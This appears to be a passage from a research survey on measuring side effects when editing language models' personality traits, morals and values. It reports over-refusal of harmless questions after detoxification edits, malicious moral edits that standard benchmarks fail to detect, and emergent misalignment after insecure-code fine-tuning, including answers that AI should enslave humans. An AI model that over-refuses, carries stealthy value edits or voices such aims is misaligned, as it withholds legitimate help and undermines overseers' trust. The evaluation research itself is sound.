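Ju and colleagues checked for unintended change with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. Llama-2-7b-chat scored 46.5% both before and after their edits, while IKE lowered its score to about 42% and MEND to about 40%. They did not measure drawdown on the other topics in the dataset. Doing so would have been of little use, because a general edit to neuroticism should change the model's opinions of those topics too.

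Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries*, also edit general traits, but they phrase each trait as if it were a fact. Their method, PALETTE, uses a variant of ROME with "I" as the subject. Most of the traits come from the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that sorts people by four either-or preferences, such as thinking versus feeling. One edit changes the model's continuation of "I usually feel more persuaded by" from "emotionally" to "factual". Changing one trait takes twelve such edits.

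This gives ROME the subject that a trait otherwise lacks, but "I" is an unusually broad subject because language models use it in all sorts of sentences. An edit towards thinking might therefore also affect "I can't help with that" or "I would see a doctor". That breadth could be useful for a general trait, but it also allows many side effects unrelated to thinking or feeling.

The edits had a moderate effect. GPT-4o judged how far replies to emotional remarks showed the wanted trait. For thinking, the edit raised the rate from 0.365 to 0.620 on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, while prompting for the trait lowered it to 0.305. On the larger Mistral 7B, the edit raised the rate only from 0.381 to 0.444, while prompting raised it to 0.585. Some of the changes may be shallow. When a user mentioned a good day at work and an evening of television, the model edited to favour feeling opened its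 reply with "Feeling great!" Hwang and colleagues interpret this as a cheerful tone that adds empathy, but the edit may have done little more than make the word "feeling" more likely.

Hwang and colleagues check for damage with GPT ratings of how natural and coherent the replies sound, and with HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Qwen solved 14% of these problems before the edits and between 10% and 14% afterwards. The edit towards "perceiving", the preference for spontaneity over planning, did worst on all three checks. The table for Mistral has exactly the same 27 figures as the one for Qwen, presumably because of a copying error, so it is poor evidence for their claim that Mistral shows the same decline.

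Hwang and colleagues also found that the unedited Qwen and Mistral scored high in agreeableness (0.83 and 0.85) and low in neuroticism (0.23 and 0.22). Using a classifier, Mao and colleagues had found nearly the reverse in their models, which seemed to show neuroticism often and agreeableness rarely. The two studies used different judges as well as different models and tasks, so it would be unwise to rely too much on the exact trait scores.

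Zheng and colleagues' method, DPN-LE, likewise raises or lowers a Big Five trait in general, by steering a small set of neurons. They test its effect on fluency, grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and factual questions (HotpotQA and TriviaQA). Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy in mathematics was 75.4% without steering. It fell by an average of 10.3 percentage points when they raised a trait and 5.1 when they lowered one. With an earlier neuron-editing method, NPTI, the average losses were larger, at 16.0 points for raising a trait and 40.8 for lowering one.

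DPN-LE's average trait score of 9.11 out of 10 is close to NPTI's 9.43, but it seems to come from stronger steering than DPN-LE's capability results do. Zheng and colleagues measured the losses in mathematics at a steering strength of 0.8, and in a separate experiment that varied the strength, DPN-LE's average trait score at 0.8 was only 8.02. Stronger steering would probably do more damage, so a fair comparison would take the trait score and the capability loss from the same edit. MEND's low drawdown should be read next to its trait accuracy for the same reason.

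### What a topic-tied score can measure

Tying a trait to a topic is a sensible way to measure locality when the person editing the model cares about only that topic. A company might want its chatbot to stop disparaging a competitor's product. An auditor might want to know whether somebody has planted a preference for a political party in a model, and whether removing it affects anything else. In these cases, the intended change is limited to one topic, so high drawdown on other topics is a bad result.

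Even so, the existing tests could be better, because both ConvSent and PersonalityEdit draw their outer topics from a long list of mostly unrelated things. After an edit about Coldplay, questions about the singer Chris Martin or other stadium bands would be more informative, like CounterFact's questions about organisations in the same city. Evaluators should also ask questions about Coldplay that don't call for an opinion, such as when the band formed. ROME often damages other facts about the subject of a factual edit, and a dislike of a band could similarly affect a model's account of the band's history.

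Prompts closer to the topic would again cause some disagreement about scope. For example, if an edit is meant to make a model think less of a political party, people might disagree about whether the model should also think less of the party's leader, or of a tax the party proposes. But the disputed prompts would be a small share of everything people ask, so an evaluator could leave them out and test the rest.

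The workaround is much less useful to someone who wants to edit a general disposition. A person who is gloomy about Coldplay and cheerful about everything else just dislikes Coldplay and isn't neurotic. An edit that produced this pattern in a model would get a perfect drawdown on PersonalityEdit, but an editor who wanted a neurotic model would consider it a failure to generalize.

Such an editor would also read the drawdown figures differently. IKE's drawdown of 14.11 looks like damage if only the inner topic should change, but to this editor it would be partly a sign of success if the model had become neurotic about the outer topics as well. Mao and colleagues ran their trait classifier only on opinions of the inner topic, so we can't tell from their results how much of the drawdown came from the trait and how much from the prompt disturbing the answers in other ways. Running the same classifier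 on the outer topics would help to separate the two.

One could try to build a general trait out of topic-tied edits by making the model neurotic about Coldplay, then about Arras, and so on through PersonalityEdit's 2,000 topics. Mitchell and colleagues define the scope of several edits as the union of their separate scopes, so 1,999 topics are still outside the scope after one edit, and half are after 1,000 edits. After the last edit, the model may be neurotic in its opinions generally, but no topics are left outside the scope for measuring drawdown.

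## Capability tests and small weight changes as substitutes

Most papers on general traits report scores on general benchmarks instead of locality, as Ju, Hwang, Zheng and their colleagues do for personality. Some also report how few of the model's weights the edit changed. Both are useful to know, but an edit can pass either check and still change the model's values a great deal.

### Moral scenarios as triples

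Huang and colleagues edit moral behaviour, and their paper shows a broad change in behaviour that its capability scores do not detect. Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, has 1,001 scenarios from existing datasets, arranged in three tiers. The first covers everyday social norms. In the second, the model judges fairly clear cases. In the third, it says what it would do in a dilemma, such as when a family asks a doctor to end the life of a terminally ill relative who can no longer speak.

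These scenarios become triples in two ways. In the first, the scenario is the subject and the model's action is the object. For example, when a student discusses a group project with the other members, the edit changes the action from giving them credit to exaggerating one's own contribution. In the second, the action is the subject and a moral verdict is the object, and the edit reverses the verdict. For some scenarios, GPT-4.1 also wrote a short summary, such as "discussing group project contributions", and a question containing exactly those words. This probably helps ROME, which needs a subject.

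Some edits are benevolent and others malevolent. ROME and a restrained form of fine-tuning called FT-M usually produced the intended answer on the edited scenario. In-context editing was less consistent. On proprietary models, whose weights Huang and colleagues couldn't change, it worked much better for benevolent edits than for malevolent ones, which often failed on newer models.

### One edit, many scenarios

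Huang and colleagues keep the fact-editing constraint that nothing outside the edited scenarios may change, so an edit about credit for a group project must not affect what the model says about euthanasia.

They then test whether a single edit can shift a model's morals in general by comparing its moral accuracy, the share of scenarios on which it gives the answer labelled as right, before and after the edit. Single edits shifted moral accuracy in all three tiers. ROME and FT-M shifted it more than in-context editing did, and it made little difference whether the edit targeted an action or a verdict. The sizes of the shifts appear in bar charts, and the text gives only their direction and rough ranking.

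The constraint rules out any shift on unedited scenarios, but Huang and colleagues conclude that the technique supports both precise adjustments to one scenario and broader shifts in moral alignment. Either can be a reasonable goal, but one edit can't achieve both. If an edit meant to change only the answer about the group project also changes the answer about euthanasia, it has failed. Huang and colleagues don't report a locality score that would show how often this happens.

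Moral accuracy also reveals little about how an edit changed the model. The datasets have balanced labels, so a model that gave the same verdict on everything would score about 50%. If an edit lowered accuracy from 90% to 50% (invented numbers), the model might have lost the ability to tell right from wrong, or just learned to give the same verdict every time. A score far below 50% would be better evidence that the model had come to prefer the wrong answers.

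### Four scores that hardly move

To check for side effects, Huang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B four standard tests. BoolQ and NaturalQuestions cover general knowledge, GSM8K is grade-school mathematics, and NLI asks whether one statement follows from another. These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over five edits:

| Edit | BoolQ | NaturalQuestions | GSM8K | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
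| None | 62.20 | 33.00 | 99.60 | 85.20 |
| ROME, malevolent | 61.76 | 33.52 | 99.56 | 84.56 |
| ROME, benevolent | 61.00 | 33.12 | 99.44 | 84.48 |
| FT-M, malevolent | 61.16 | 33.20 | 99.60 | 85.12 |
| FT-M, benevolent | 61.36 | 32.68 | 99.60 | 85.08 |

The unedited scores are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 questions per test. If so, malevolent ROME edits changed the BoolQ, NaturalQuestions and NLI scores by only two or three questions each.

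Huang and colleagues take the table as evidence that the edits have few side effects and that they are stealthy, meaning that a user would be unlikely to notice a malicious edit. Both conclusions are hard to accept together. The edits count as stealthy because the four tests miss a moral shift that Huang and colleagues measured elsewhere in the paper. Tests that miss this shift would probably miss other changes in the model's values too, so they are poor evidence that no other values changed.

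Capability tests miss the shift because the right answers don't depend on the model's values. A multiplication problem, for example, can't reveal whether a model gives false praise. A moral edit applies to almost none of these questions, so the score can stay the same whether the edit always works or never does. There are exceptions, such as a model that lied about everything, which would lose marks on BoolQ, but a model that lied only to get credit for other people's work would not.

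Readers also couldn't tell from the table which edits were meant to make the model kinder. On three of the four tests, ROME's benevolent edits moved the average further from the unedited score than its malevolent edits did. *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (2024), two of whose authors also worked on BehaviorBench, reports a similar result for edits that inject misinformation or bias. Scores on GSM8K, NLI and two knowledge tests hardly changed after such an edit, and they didn't differ noticeably from the scores after edits that corrected a model's errors.

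*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026; a different team from PersonalityEdit's) includes BehaviorBench scenarios in a larger collection of malicious edits. It too concludes that such edits are hard to detect because general capabilities largely survive. But it also reports an ordinary locality score for questions that take one step of reasoning, and ROME scored only 41.7% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. So good benchmark scores don't guarantee even good conventional locality.

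### An implausible baseline

The unedited model's 99.6% on GSM8K is hard to believe. In its model card for Llama 3, Meta reports 79.6% for the same 8-billion-parameter model, with eight examples in the prompt and step-by-step reasoning, and only 93.0% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Zheng and colleagues measured 75.4% for the smaller model before they steered it.

Huang and colleagues' prompt asks for the answer in numerals without additional context. This should have made the test harder, because it leaves the model no room to write out its working. Huang and colleagues don't explain the high score. Perhaps their scoring accepted wrong answers or their questions were unusually easy.

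If the scoring accepted nearly any number, a model that had lost the ability to multiply could also have scored 99.6%, and the steady score wouldn't show that the edits had preserved mathematical ability. The other three baselines are not suspiciously high, so the table still provides some evidence that the edits left general knowledge and simple inference intact.

### Side effects of detoxification

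Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, used similar tests, and one of them did register a change in disposition, though more or less by accident. (This is a different group from the Wang team that surveyed knowledge editing.)

Their benchmark, SafeEdit, tests edits that make a model refuse harmful requests, including those a user has disguised with an attack prompt, such as a story in which a villain explains his plan. Each edit uses one such request, with a safe and an unsafe reply. Unlike Huang and colleagues, they state from the start that the edit should also work on other harmful questions and other attack prompts. The intended scope is therefore broad but excludes ordinary requests.

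Their own editor, DINM, finds the layer where the model's internal states differ most between the safe and the unsafe reply. It then fine-tunes part of that layer to minimize

c_edit · L_e + L_c

L_e is low when the model is likely to give the safe reply. L_c is the KL divergence between the original and the edited model on an ordinary request, and c_edit sets the balance between L_e and L_c. So Wang and colleagues penalise behavioural deviation outside the scope when they make the edit, but they don't use it to evaluate the result.

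Instead, they report three scores. The fluency score falls when replies to malicious prompts become repetitive. The TriviaQA score measures factual knowledge, and the XSum score measures how much the wording of the model's news summaries overlaps with that of reference summaries.

| Model | Editor | Safe replies to new malicious prompts (%) | Fluency | TriviaQA (%) | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
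| Llama-2-7B-Chat | None | 43.5 | 6.66 | 55.2 | 22.3 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | DINM | 86.7 | 5.28 | 53.4 | 20.2 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 47.3 | 5.34 | 51.2 | 16.4 |
| Mistral-7B | DINM | 96.8 | 4.58 | 47.5 | 13.0 |

They describe the damage as relatively minor, but they investigated why Mistral's TriviaQA score fell. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, the edited model tended to respond with an apology and a statement that it had no opinions or biases. The edit had made it refuse harmless questions. TriviaQA counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so the apparent loss of knowledge was at least partly a change in disposition, and the model may still have encoded the correct answer, The Hague.

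In a separate comparison, Mistral's TriviaQA score fell from 51% to about 10% after fine-tuning on safe replies, and to about 6% after DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. Wang and colleagues don't say whether refusals explain these losses too, but it seems likely.

The excessive refusals lowered the TriviaQA score because a model loses marks when it refuses a trivia question. Exaggerating one's share of a group project does not affect the score on TriviaQA or any of the other tests that Huang and colleagues used.

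*Adaptive Detoxification* (2025) adds a more direct test to SafeEdit. The test compares the original and edited models' answers to harmless requests and averages their similarity in meaning. If the edited model apologizes instead of answering "The Hague", it should get a low score even if nobody has recorded the right answer. This test suits detoxification because an edit against harmful replies shouldn't change harmless ones. It would work badly for an edit meant to make the model warmer, which should change replies to harmless requests.

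### Training on insecure code

A change in disposition can also appear on prompts very unlike the training examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model gave none. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Models didn't show this pattern after training on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly requested it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing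 Coherence* (2026) reports a similar effect in Llama-3.3-70B, whose misaligned rate rose from zero to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment varies from question to question. An evaluator with a short list of questions could therefore easily underestimate it.

### Few weights, many replies

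A small change to the weights does not show that an edit is precise, although the terminology can suggest that it does. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) uses "locality" to mean that an edit touches only a small subset of the model's parameters, and "specificity" to mean that only the target fact changes. Most papers on editing use "locality" for something close to the second meaning. The terms parameter locality and behavioural locality distinguish the two properties, since an edit can have either one without the other.

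In-context editing is the simplest example. A system prompt changes no weights, so its parameter locality is perfect, but it can change the tone of every reply. It can also reduce capability. DINM adds a standing instruction to each request, and when Wang and colleagues tested that instruction alone, with no weight changes, Mistral's TriviaQA score fell from 51.2% to 40.8%, a larger drop than with the full method.

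Changes to very few weights can have effects that are just as broad. If a model has 8 billion parameters and 4,096 activations per layer, permanently adding a steering vector to one layer adds 4,096 parameters, or about 0.00005% of the total, and changes that layer's activations on every prompt. Betley and colleagues also cite work in which a single rank-1 adapter, a very small addition to a model's weights, was enough to produce broad misalignment.

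Reordering the neurons inside a layer, and moving their incoming and outgoing weights with them, changes almost every entry in that layer's weight matrices but leaves the model's outputs exactly the same.

A weight change can be small in rank but large in norm, which measures the update's overall size. ROME always makes a rank-one change to one matrix. But when Benz and colleagues used it to change GPT-2 XL's location for China to Antarctica, the norm of the update was about a thousand times larger than usual, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold. This can happen when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. An unusually large norm is therefore a good warning that an edit may have broken the model, but a normal norm is much weaker evidence that the model's behaviour is mostly unchanged, since ROME's ordinary edits often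 alter other facts about the same subject.

### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

An edit might have fewer side effects if it changed the weights exactly where the model stores what is being edited. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this idea for facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues had used to choose a layer for ROME.

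In one example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the location of the Space Needle. Adding noise to the tokens of "Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and leaves the noise in place. The tracing effect is

p(Seattle | noisy subject, restored activations) − p(Seattle | noisy subject)

A large effect suggests that those layers carry the information that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

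Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J got right and used ROME to edit each one at nine layers. If editing a fact where it is stored helped, the edits should have worked best at layers with large tracing effects. At ROME's usual layer, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. Across all nine layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, the tracing effect explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

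The choice of layer probably matters so much because edits at the last layer work badly. At every other layer Hase and colleagues tested, ROME's average success was above 96%, even where tracing showed little sign of the fact. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit at one can override information from another. They reached similar conclusions when they measured how well neighbouring facts survived, so where a fact seemed to be stored predicted behavioural locality no better than it predicted edit success.

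This study covers short factual prompts and two fairly old models, so its findings may not hold for traits. The best evidence that location matters for dispositions comes from DINM. When Wang and colleagues edited a random layer instead of the one DINM selects, the average share of safe replies fell from 96.6% to 67.9% on Mistral and from 88.6% to 80.3% on Llama-2. But a random layer is a weak comparison. Hase and colleagues also found that some layers are better to edit than others, and that always editing a good one could work about as well. To show that finding the "toxic" layer for each request adds anything, Wang and colleagues would need to compare DINM with editing a fixed, well-chosen layer.

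Causal tracing results can also change with the wording of the prompt. In a few trials, Benz and colleagues traced GPT-2 XL's knowledge of the Space Needle's location to layer 18 with one wording and to layer 14 with another.

### What capability tests do catch

Capability tests are good at showing whether an edit has broken the model. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024), Llama-2-7B's benchmark scores collapsed after fewer than ten edits with the Knowledge Neurons method, while the editors MEND and PMET largely preserved its abilities. Edits to dispositions carry the same risk. When Zheng and colleagues steered a personality trait upwards, their model's mathematics score fell by about ten points. Most people who wanted a more agreeable model would want to know about such a loss.

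A score can fall because the model has forgotten the answers, started to refuse, or lost the ability to write a coherent sentence. Reading a few dozen replies usually shows which. A steady score makes all three less likely, at least for the kinds of question in the test. Whether the model has become less honest or more willing to cause harm is a separate question, and *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* examines safety separately from general ability.

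## Notions of locality that survive

The most direct way to find out whether an edit for warmth has made a model less honest is to measure the model's honesty before and after the edit. An evaluator can do the same for many other dispositions, and this gives one version of locality that works for broad traits. Another version holds the facts in an answer fixed and lets the tone vary. An evaluator can also compare the edited model with a model that already has the trait, instead of with the unedited one. None of these needs prompts outside the edit's scope, which broad traits hardly have. (Topic-tied edits are a fourth case in which locality still works, but only for editors who care about a single topic.)

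### Locality between traits

Suppose an evaluator scores a model on many traits before and after an edit, using the same prompts and scale. Δ_target is the shift in the trait the editor meant to change, and Δ_j is the shift in some other trait j. An edit can change nearly every reply and still leave the other traits unchanged, so the limit of 1 − cg on unchanged outputs doesn't matter here.

Demanding that every Δ_j be zero would be too strict, though, because traits tend to move together. Agreeable people are on average somewhat less neurotic, for example, so an agreeable model that is also a little calmer may not have suffered any damage. The evaluator can subtract this expected co-movement:

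residual_j = Δ_j − b_j · Δ_target

The slope b_j is the amount by which trait j should move when the target trait rises by one point. Here is an invented example of an edit that raises agreeableness by a full point:

| Trait | Shift | Slope | Expected shift | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness (target) | +1.0 | | | |
| Neuroticism | −0.3 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Sycophancy | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.10 | +0.40 |

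Neuroticism fell about as much as expected from the rise in agreeableness. Sycophancy rose five times as much as expected, so the edit probably did something besides making the model more agreeable.

An edit that does nothing has residuals of zero, so residuals mean little unless the target shift is reported with them. The method also detects changes only in traits that are measured. If nobody scores the model for political bias, an edit could make its outputs politically biased while every residual stayed near zero.

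### Off-target shifts in a safety benchmark

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured this kind of side effect on a large scale. They steered three models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, to refuse fewer harmful requests, hallucinate less or show less demographic bias. They used five steering methods and then scored the models on everything else in a collection of 18 datasets, which covers sycophancy, political views, commonsense morality and reasoning, among other things. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

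entanglement = √( average of (score after − score before)² over the off-target datasets )

This is locality between traits with every slope set to zero, because Siu and colleagues subtract no expected co-movement.

The shifts were often large. Scores for social behaviours such as sycophancy worsened by up to 76%, and removing refusals lowered scores on commonsense morality by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved political views by as much as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another, although neither direction is obviously connected to hallucinating less. Average entanglement with reasoning stayed below 2% in every case, so someone who tested these models only on reasoning benchmarks would have seen almost no change.

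The entanglement formula squares each shift, so it counts improvements as damage. Siu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B to reduce one kind of hallucination, in which the model makes claims that have no support in its training data or the prompt. One method also reduced a second kind, in which the model contradicts a text in the prompt, while another method made that kind worse. Both changes to the second kind add to entanglement, but most editors would welcome the first. A positive slope between the two kinds of hallucination would distinguish the first change from the second.

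Averaging can also hide a serious problem. If the score on one of 16 off-target datasets shifts by 40 points and the other 15 scores don't change, entanglement is only 10 points. Siu and colleagues therefore also report the shift on each dataset, which is more useful than the average.

The standard setting discarded any steering vector that changed the model's next-token distribution on ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. The filter suits an edit to refusals, which should leave responses to harmless requests unchanged. An edit to increase warmth is meant to change those responses, so the filter would discard vectors for having the intended effect.

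### Slopes from human psychology

Subtracting expected co-movement requires slopes, which estimate how much one trait changes with another, and human personality data are the obvious source. The Big Two model, a common summary, groups the Big Five traits into two clusters: stability (agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism) and plasticity (extraversion and openness).

Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, tested whether steered models follow this pattern. They made a steering vector for each trait from 500 statements that express it and 500 that express its opposite. They steered 13 models up and down on each trait at a range of strengths and scored all five traits every time. The scores came from the models' short replies to scenarios, such as coming across children throwing rocks at a tied-up dog.

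Blas and colleagues checked four pairs of traits in each of 13 models, and the pattern matched human psychology in 46% of cases. That is much better than guessing, because a match required the right sign in all four relevant correlations (steering either trait, in either direction). But no model matched on all four pairs. Agreeableness and conscientiousness moved together as predicted in ten models, while neuroticism and conscientiousness moved in opposite directions as predicted in only one. The link between agreeableness and neuroticism, which the invented example relies on, held in nine. In the other four, an evaluator who used the human slope would sometimes have subtracted a shift in the wrong direction.

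They also report a leakage score, which was between 0.4 and 0.7 in several of the models. They describe it as the average movement of the other traits per unit of steering, but the formula averages correlations, which don't measure how far a trait moved. Suppose agreeableness rises from 3 to 5 while openness rises linearly with it from 3.0 to 3.1. The correlation is 1, but the slope is only 0.05, and few editors would worry about such a small change in openness.

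The residual formula also assumes that the other traits change linearly. The steered trait changed roughly linearly in 96% of cases, but the other traits did so in only 56%. A single slope will therefore often predict their shifts poorly, and it would be safer to estimate the expected shift separately for weak and strong edits.

Even if models matched human slopes perfectly, a more basic problem would remain. Human correlations mostly describe how people differ from one another. Agreeable people may be calmer than disagreeable people because of their upbringing or circumstances, so making one person more agreeable wouldn't necessarily make that person calmer. An edit changes a single model, so the relevant question is how changing one trait in an individual affects that individual's other traits.

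### Slopes from prompted models

An evaluator could instead prompt the unedited model with a range of personas and see which traits vary together. This at least measures the model being edited, but the slopes relating one trait to another differ greatly between models.

Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, did this for agreeableness and sycophancy. They wrote 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and gave them to 13 models with up to 20 billion parameters. Each model rated how agreeable each persona was on a standard questionnaire. Then, in character, it answered 4,950 prompts in which a user states an opinion and asks for agreement.

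Agreeableness and sycophancy had a significant positive correlation in nine of the 13 models, but the correlation ranged from −0.48 to 0.87 across all 13. Multiplying each correlation by the ratio of the two standard deviations gives a slope. The table shows approximate slopes for five of the models, with both variables on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Correlation | Slope | Sycophancy with no persona | Average sycophancy with a persona |
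|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.42 | 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.20 | −0.4 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −0.48 | −0.1 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

SmolLM3's correlation is half of Llama's, but its slope is more than twice as steep. An evaluator who applied SmolLM3's slope to Llama would excuse a large rise in sycophancy that Llama's own personas don't predict.

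The last two columns raise a further difficulty. Among Llama's personas, the more agreeable ones were more sycophantic, but 99.3% of the personas, including nearly all the agreeable ones, were less sycophantic than Llama with no persona. An edit starts from the plain model, which suggests that making it more agreeable would lower sycophancy. But the drop probably comes from having any persona rather than from agreeableness, so it isn't obvious whether an evaluator should compare personas with each other or with the plain model.

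These measurements are also fairly rough. The agreeableness scores come from the model's ratings of character descriptions, not from its behavior in those roles. Shah and colleagues detected agreement with the user by matching keywords. The personas also differ in occupation and manner of speaking, so some of the difference in sycophancy may not be due to agreeableness.

### How values move together

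Psychologists have mapped the relations among values in more detail than those among personality traits. Schwartz's theory of basic human values arranges values in a circle, with compatible ones such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides. The theory therefore predicts which other values should rise or fall when an edit raises one of them.

Some of these predictions hold in at least one large model. *Value Portrait* (2025) reports that steering GPT-4o towards power lowered its universalism score by 1.10 and raised its achievement score by 0.49, both in the direction Schwartz's theory predicts. A locality metric that counted these shifts as damage would penalize GPT-4o for relating power to other values much as people do.

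Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, come closest to calculating residuals. They steered models towards each of 20 values in turn and measured the change in how often the models chose the answer that fits each of the other values, which gave a table of 380 shifts. Some values are easy to raise with any steering vector, and some vectors raise nearly every value, so they subtracted the average of each row and each column. The remainder is the part of each shift specific to that pair of values.

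In the study, two types of steering method had clearly different effects on values other than the target. Some methods build a vector from the average difference in activations between examples that express a value and examples that don't. Others adjust the vector until the model produces the wanted answers. Both types raised the target value about equally well, so a test of that value alone would not have revealed the difference. With the first type, compatible values tended to rise and opposing ones to fall, while with the second type the shifts hardly followed Schwartz's circle.

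Abootorabi and colleagues treat agreement with the human pattern as a sign of quality. This is a reasonable way to test whether a vector captures the meaning of a value, but a less convincing goal for an editor, who may well want a model to give more weight to achievement without also giving more weight to power. Abootorabi and colleagues mention earlier work by Yipeng Kang's team, which found that values are linked differently in language models than in humans, and that the models' own links were useful for steering with fewer side effects.

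Subtracting averages also has a drawback that the simpler residual formula avoids. If a vector raises all the other values by the same amount, subtracting the row average removes the whole effect. The individual shifts can also be noisy. Abootorabi and colleagues sampled 200 pairs of answers per value and kept a tenth for testing, so one changed answer would move a score by about five percentage points.

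### Expected shifts and wanted shifts

All of these slopes describe what tends to happen, which may differ from what an editor thinks should happen. For example, if agreeable people turned out to flatter their friends a great deal, a residual based on human data would not show flattery in an assistant edited to be agreeable, even though the editor would still object to it.

In the invented example, raising the slope for sycophancy from 0.1 to 0.4 cuts the residual from 0.40 to 0.10. The edited model is the same, but it now looks quite safe. Anyone could make an edit look good by choosing generous slopes.

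As a simple precaution, the editor can set the slope to zero for any trait they don't want to rise, and use estimated slopes only where some co-movement is acceptable. Publishing the raw shifts too would let readers who disagree apply their own slopes. It would also help to repeat the measurement with the system prompts the model will have in use. Frising and Balcells found that explicit personality cues in a prompt consistently override their steering vectors, so both the target shift and the side effects could be quite different when a prompt specifies a certain character.

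### Locality within an answer

For a trait such as warmth, an evaluator can avoid much of this trouble by separating what each answer says from how it says it. For example, a user with a job interview at 10:30 might ask whether the 9:40 train, which takes 65 minutes, will get them there on time. A curt model might say no, because the train arrives at 10:45. A warmer one might wish the user luck, give the same arrival time and suggest an earlier train. If the edited model tells the user not to worry because there is plenty of time, it has become warmer but gets a fact wrong.

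The evaluator asks questions with checkable answers and ignores everything in the reply except the part to check:

content drawdown = (answers right before and wrong after) / (answers right before)

This measure uses the drawdown formula used for facts, but the prompts can come from inside the edit's scope. The warmer model should answer the question about the train differently but give the same arrival time. Most capability tests miss a lot because they give the trait little room to show, so the evaluator here deliberately picks questions where the trait could interfere with the answer.

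This requires questions with known answers and a human or machine judge that can find the relevant claim in a chatty reply. Both are easier to obtain than a set of slopes.

### Warmth and accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, provide the best evidence that such a test is worth running. They took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations with language models and had each reply rewritten in a warmer style without changing its content. They then fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewrites. To confirm that the models had become warmer, they used a score that compares how likely a text is after "The friend said" and after "The stranger said".

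Although the rewrites were supposed to preserve content, the models trained on them made more mistakes. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise across tasks was 7.43 points, from original error rates of between 4% and 35%. (The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, as does that of the later journal version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. This is larger than any of the task averages, perhaps because it includes harder conditions.)

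Scores on MMLU and GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, hardly changed, except that the small Llama lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The models also refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a developer who relied on standard benchmarks would have approved most of these edits.

The losses grew when the user's message invited a kind reply. The warm models' error rate was 6.8 points above the original models' on questions with no personal context, but 11.9 points above on the same questions when the user expressed sadness. The gap was also larger, at 11 points, when the user stated a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London. Content drawdown therefore depends a lot on how the evaluator words the question. A plain list of trivia questions would have revealed only about half as much damage as the same questions from a sad user.

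Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks on whether warmth itself caused the errors. When they trained two of the models on cold rewrites of the same conversations, errors ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before. Warm replies were shorter than the originals, but controlling for length reduced the average effect only to 6.99 points. These checks make it unlikely that fine-tuning alone caused the errors. They also show that a large change in tone need not damage accuracy, so it is fair to ask that an edit for warmth preserve it.

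One could argue that losing some accuracy is part of being warm, since kind people do tell white lies. Locality between traits could then allow some of the errors, because accuracy would be expected to change with warmth, while locality within an answer would count all of them. The stricter view seems better for medical questions, because a patient who wants a kind doctor doesn't usually want a worse diagnosis.

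Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also include fixed-content tests in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, as part of a much broader comparison. They applied 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, to two versions of Google's Gemma 2 and looked for changes in knowledge, mathematics, fluency, safety and the relevance of replies. Most side effects grew as the steering got stronger, although some weak interventions improved scores that they weren't meant to affect. The methods targeted concepts that a model can mention or use in a reply, so the results may not carry over to traits such as warmth or agreeableness.

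### Why fixed content fails for values

Requiring an edit to leave the content of responses unchanged works well for traits that mostly affect tone, but much less well for values, which are supposed to change what a model recommends.

Suppose an edit makes a model more cautious about money, and a user asks whether to invest their savings in a brother-in-law's restaurant. The original model encourages the investment, and the edited model advises against it. This change in content is the purpose of the edit, so a test that required the same recommendation would penalize the intended effect.

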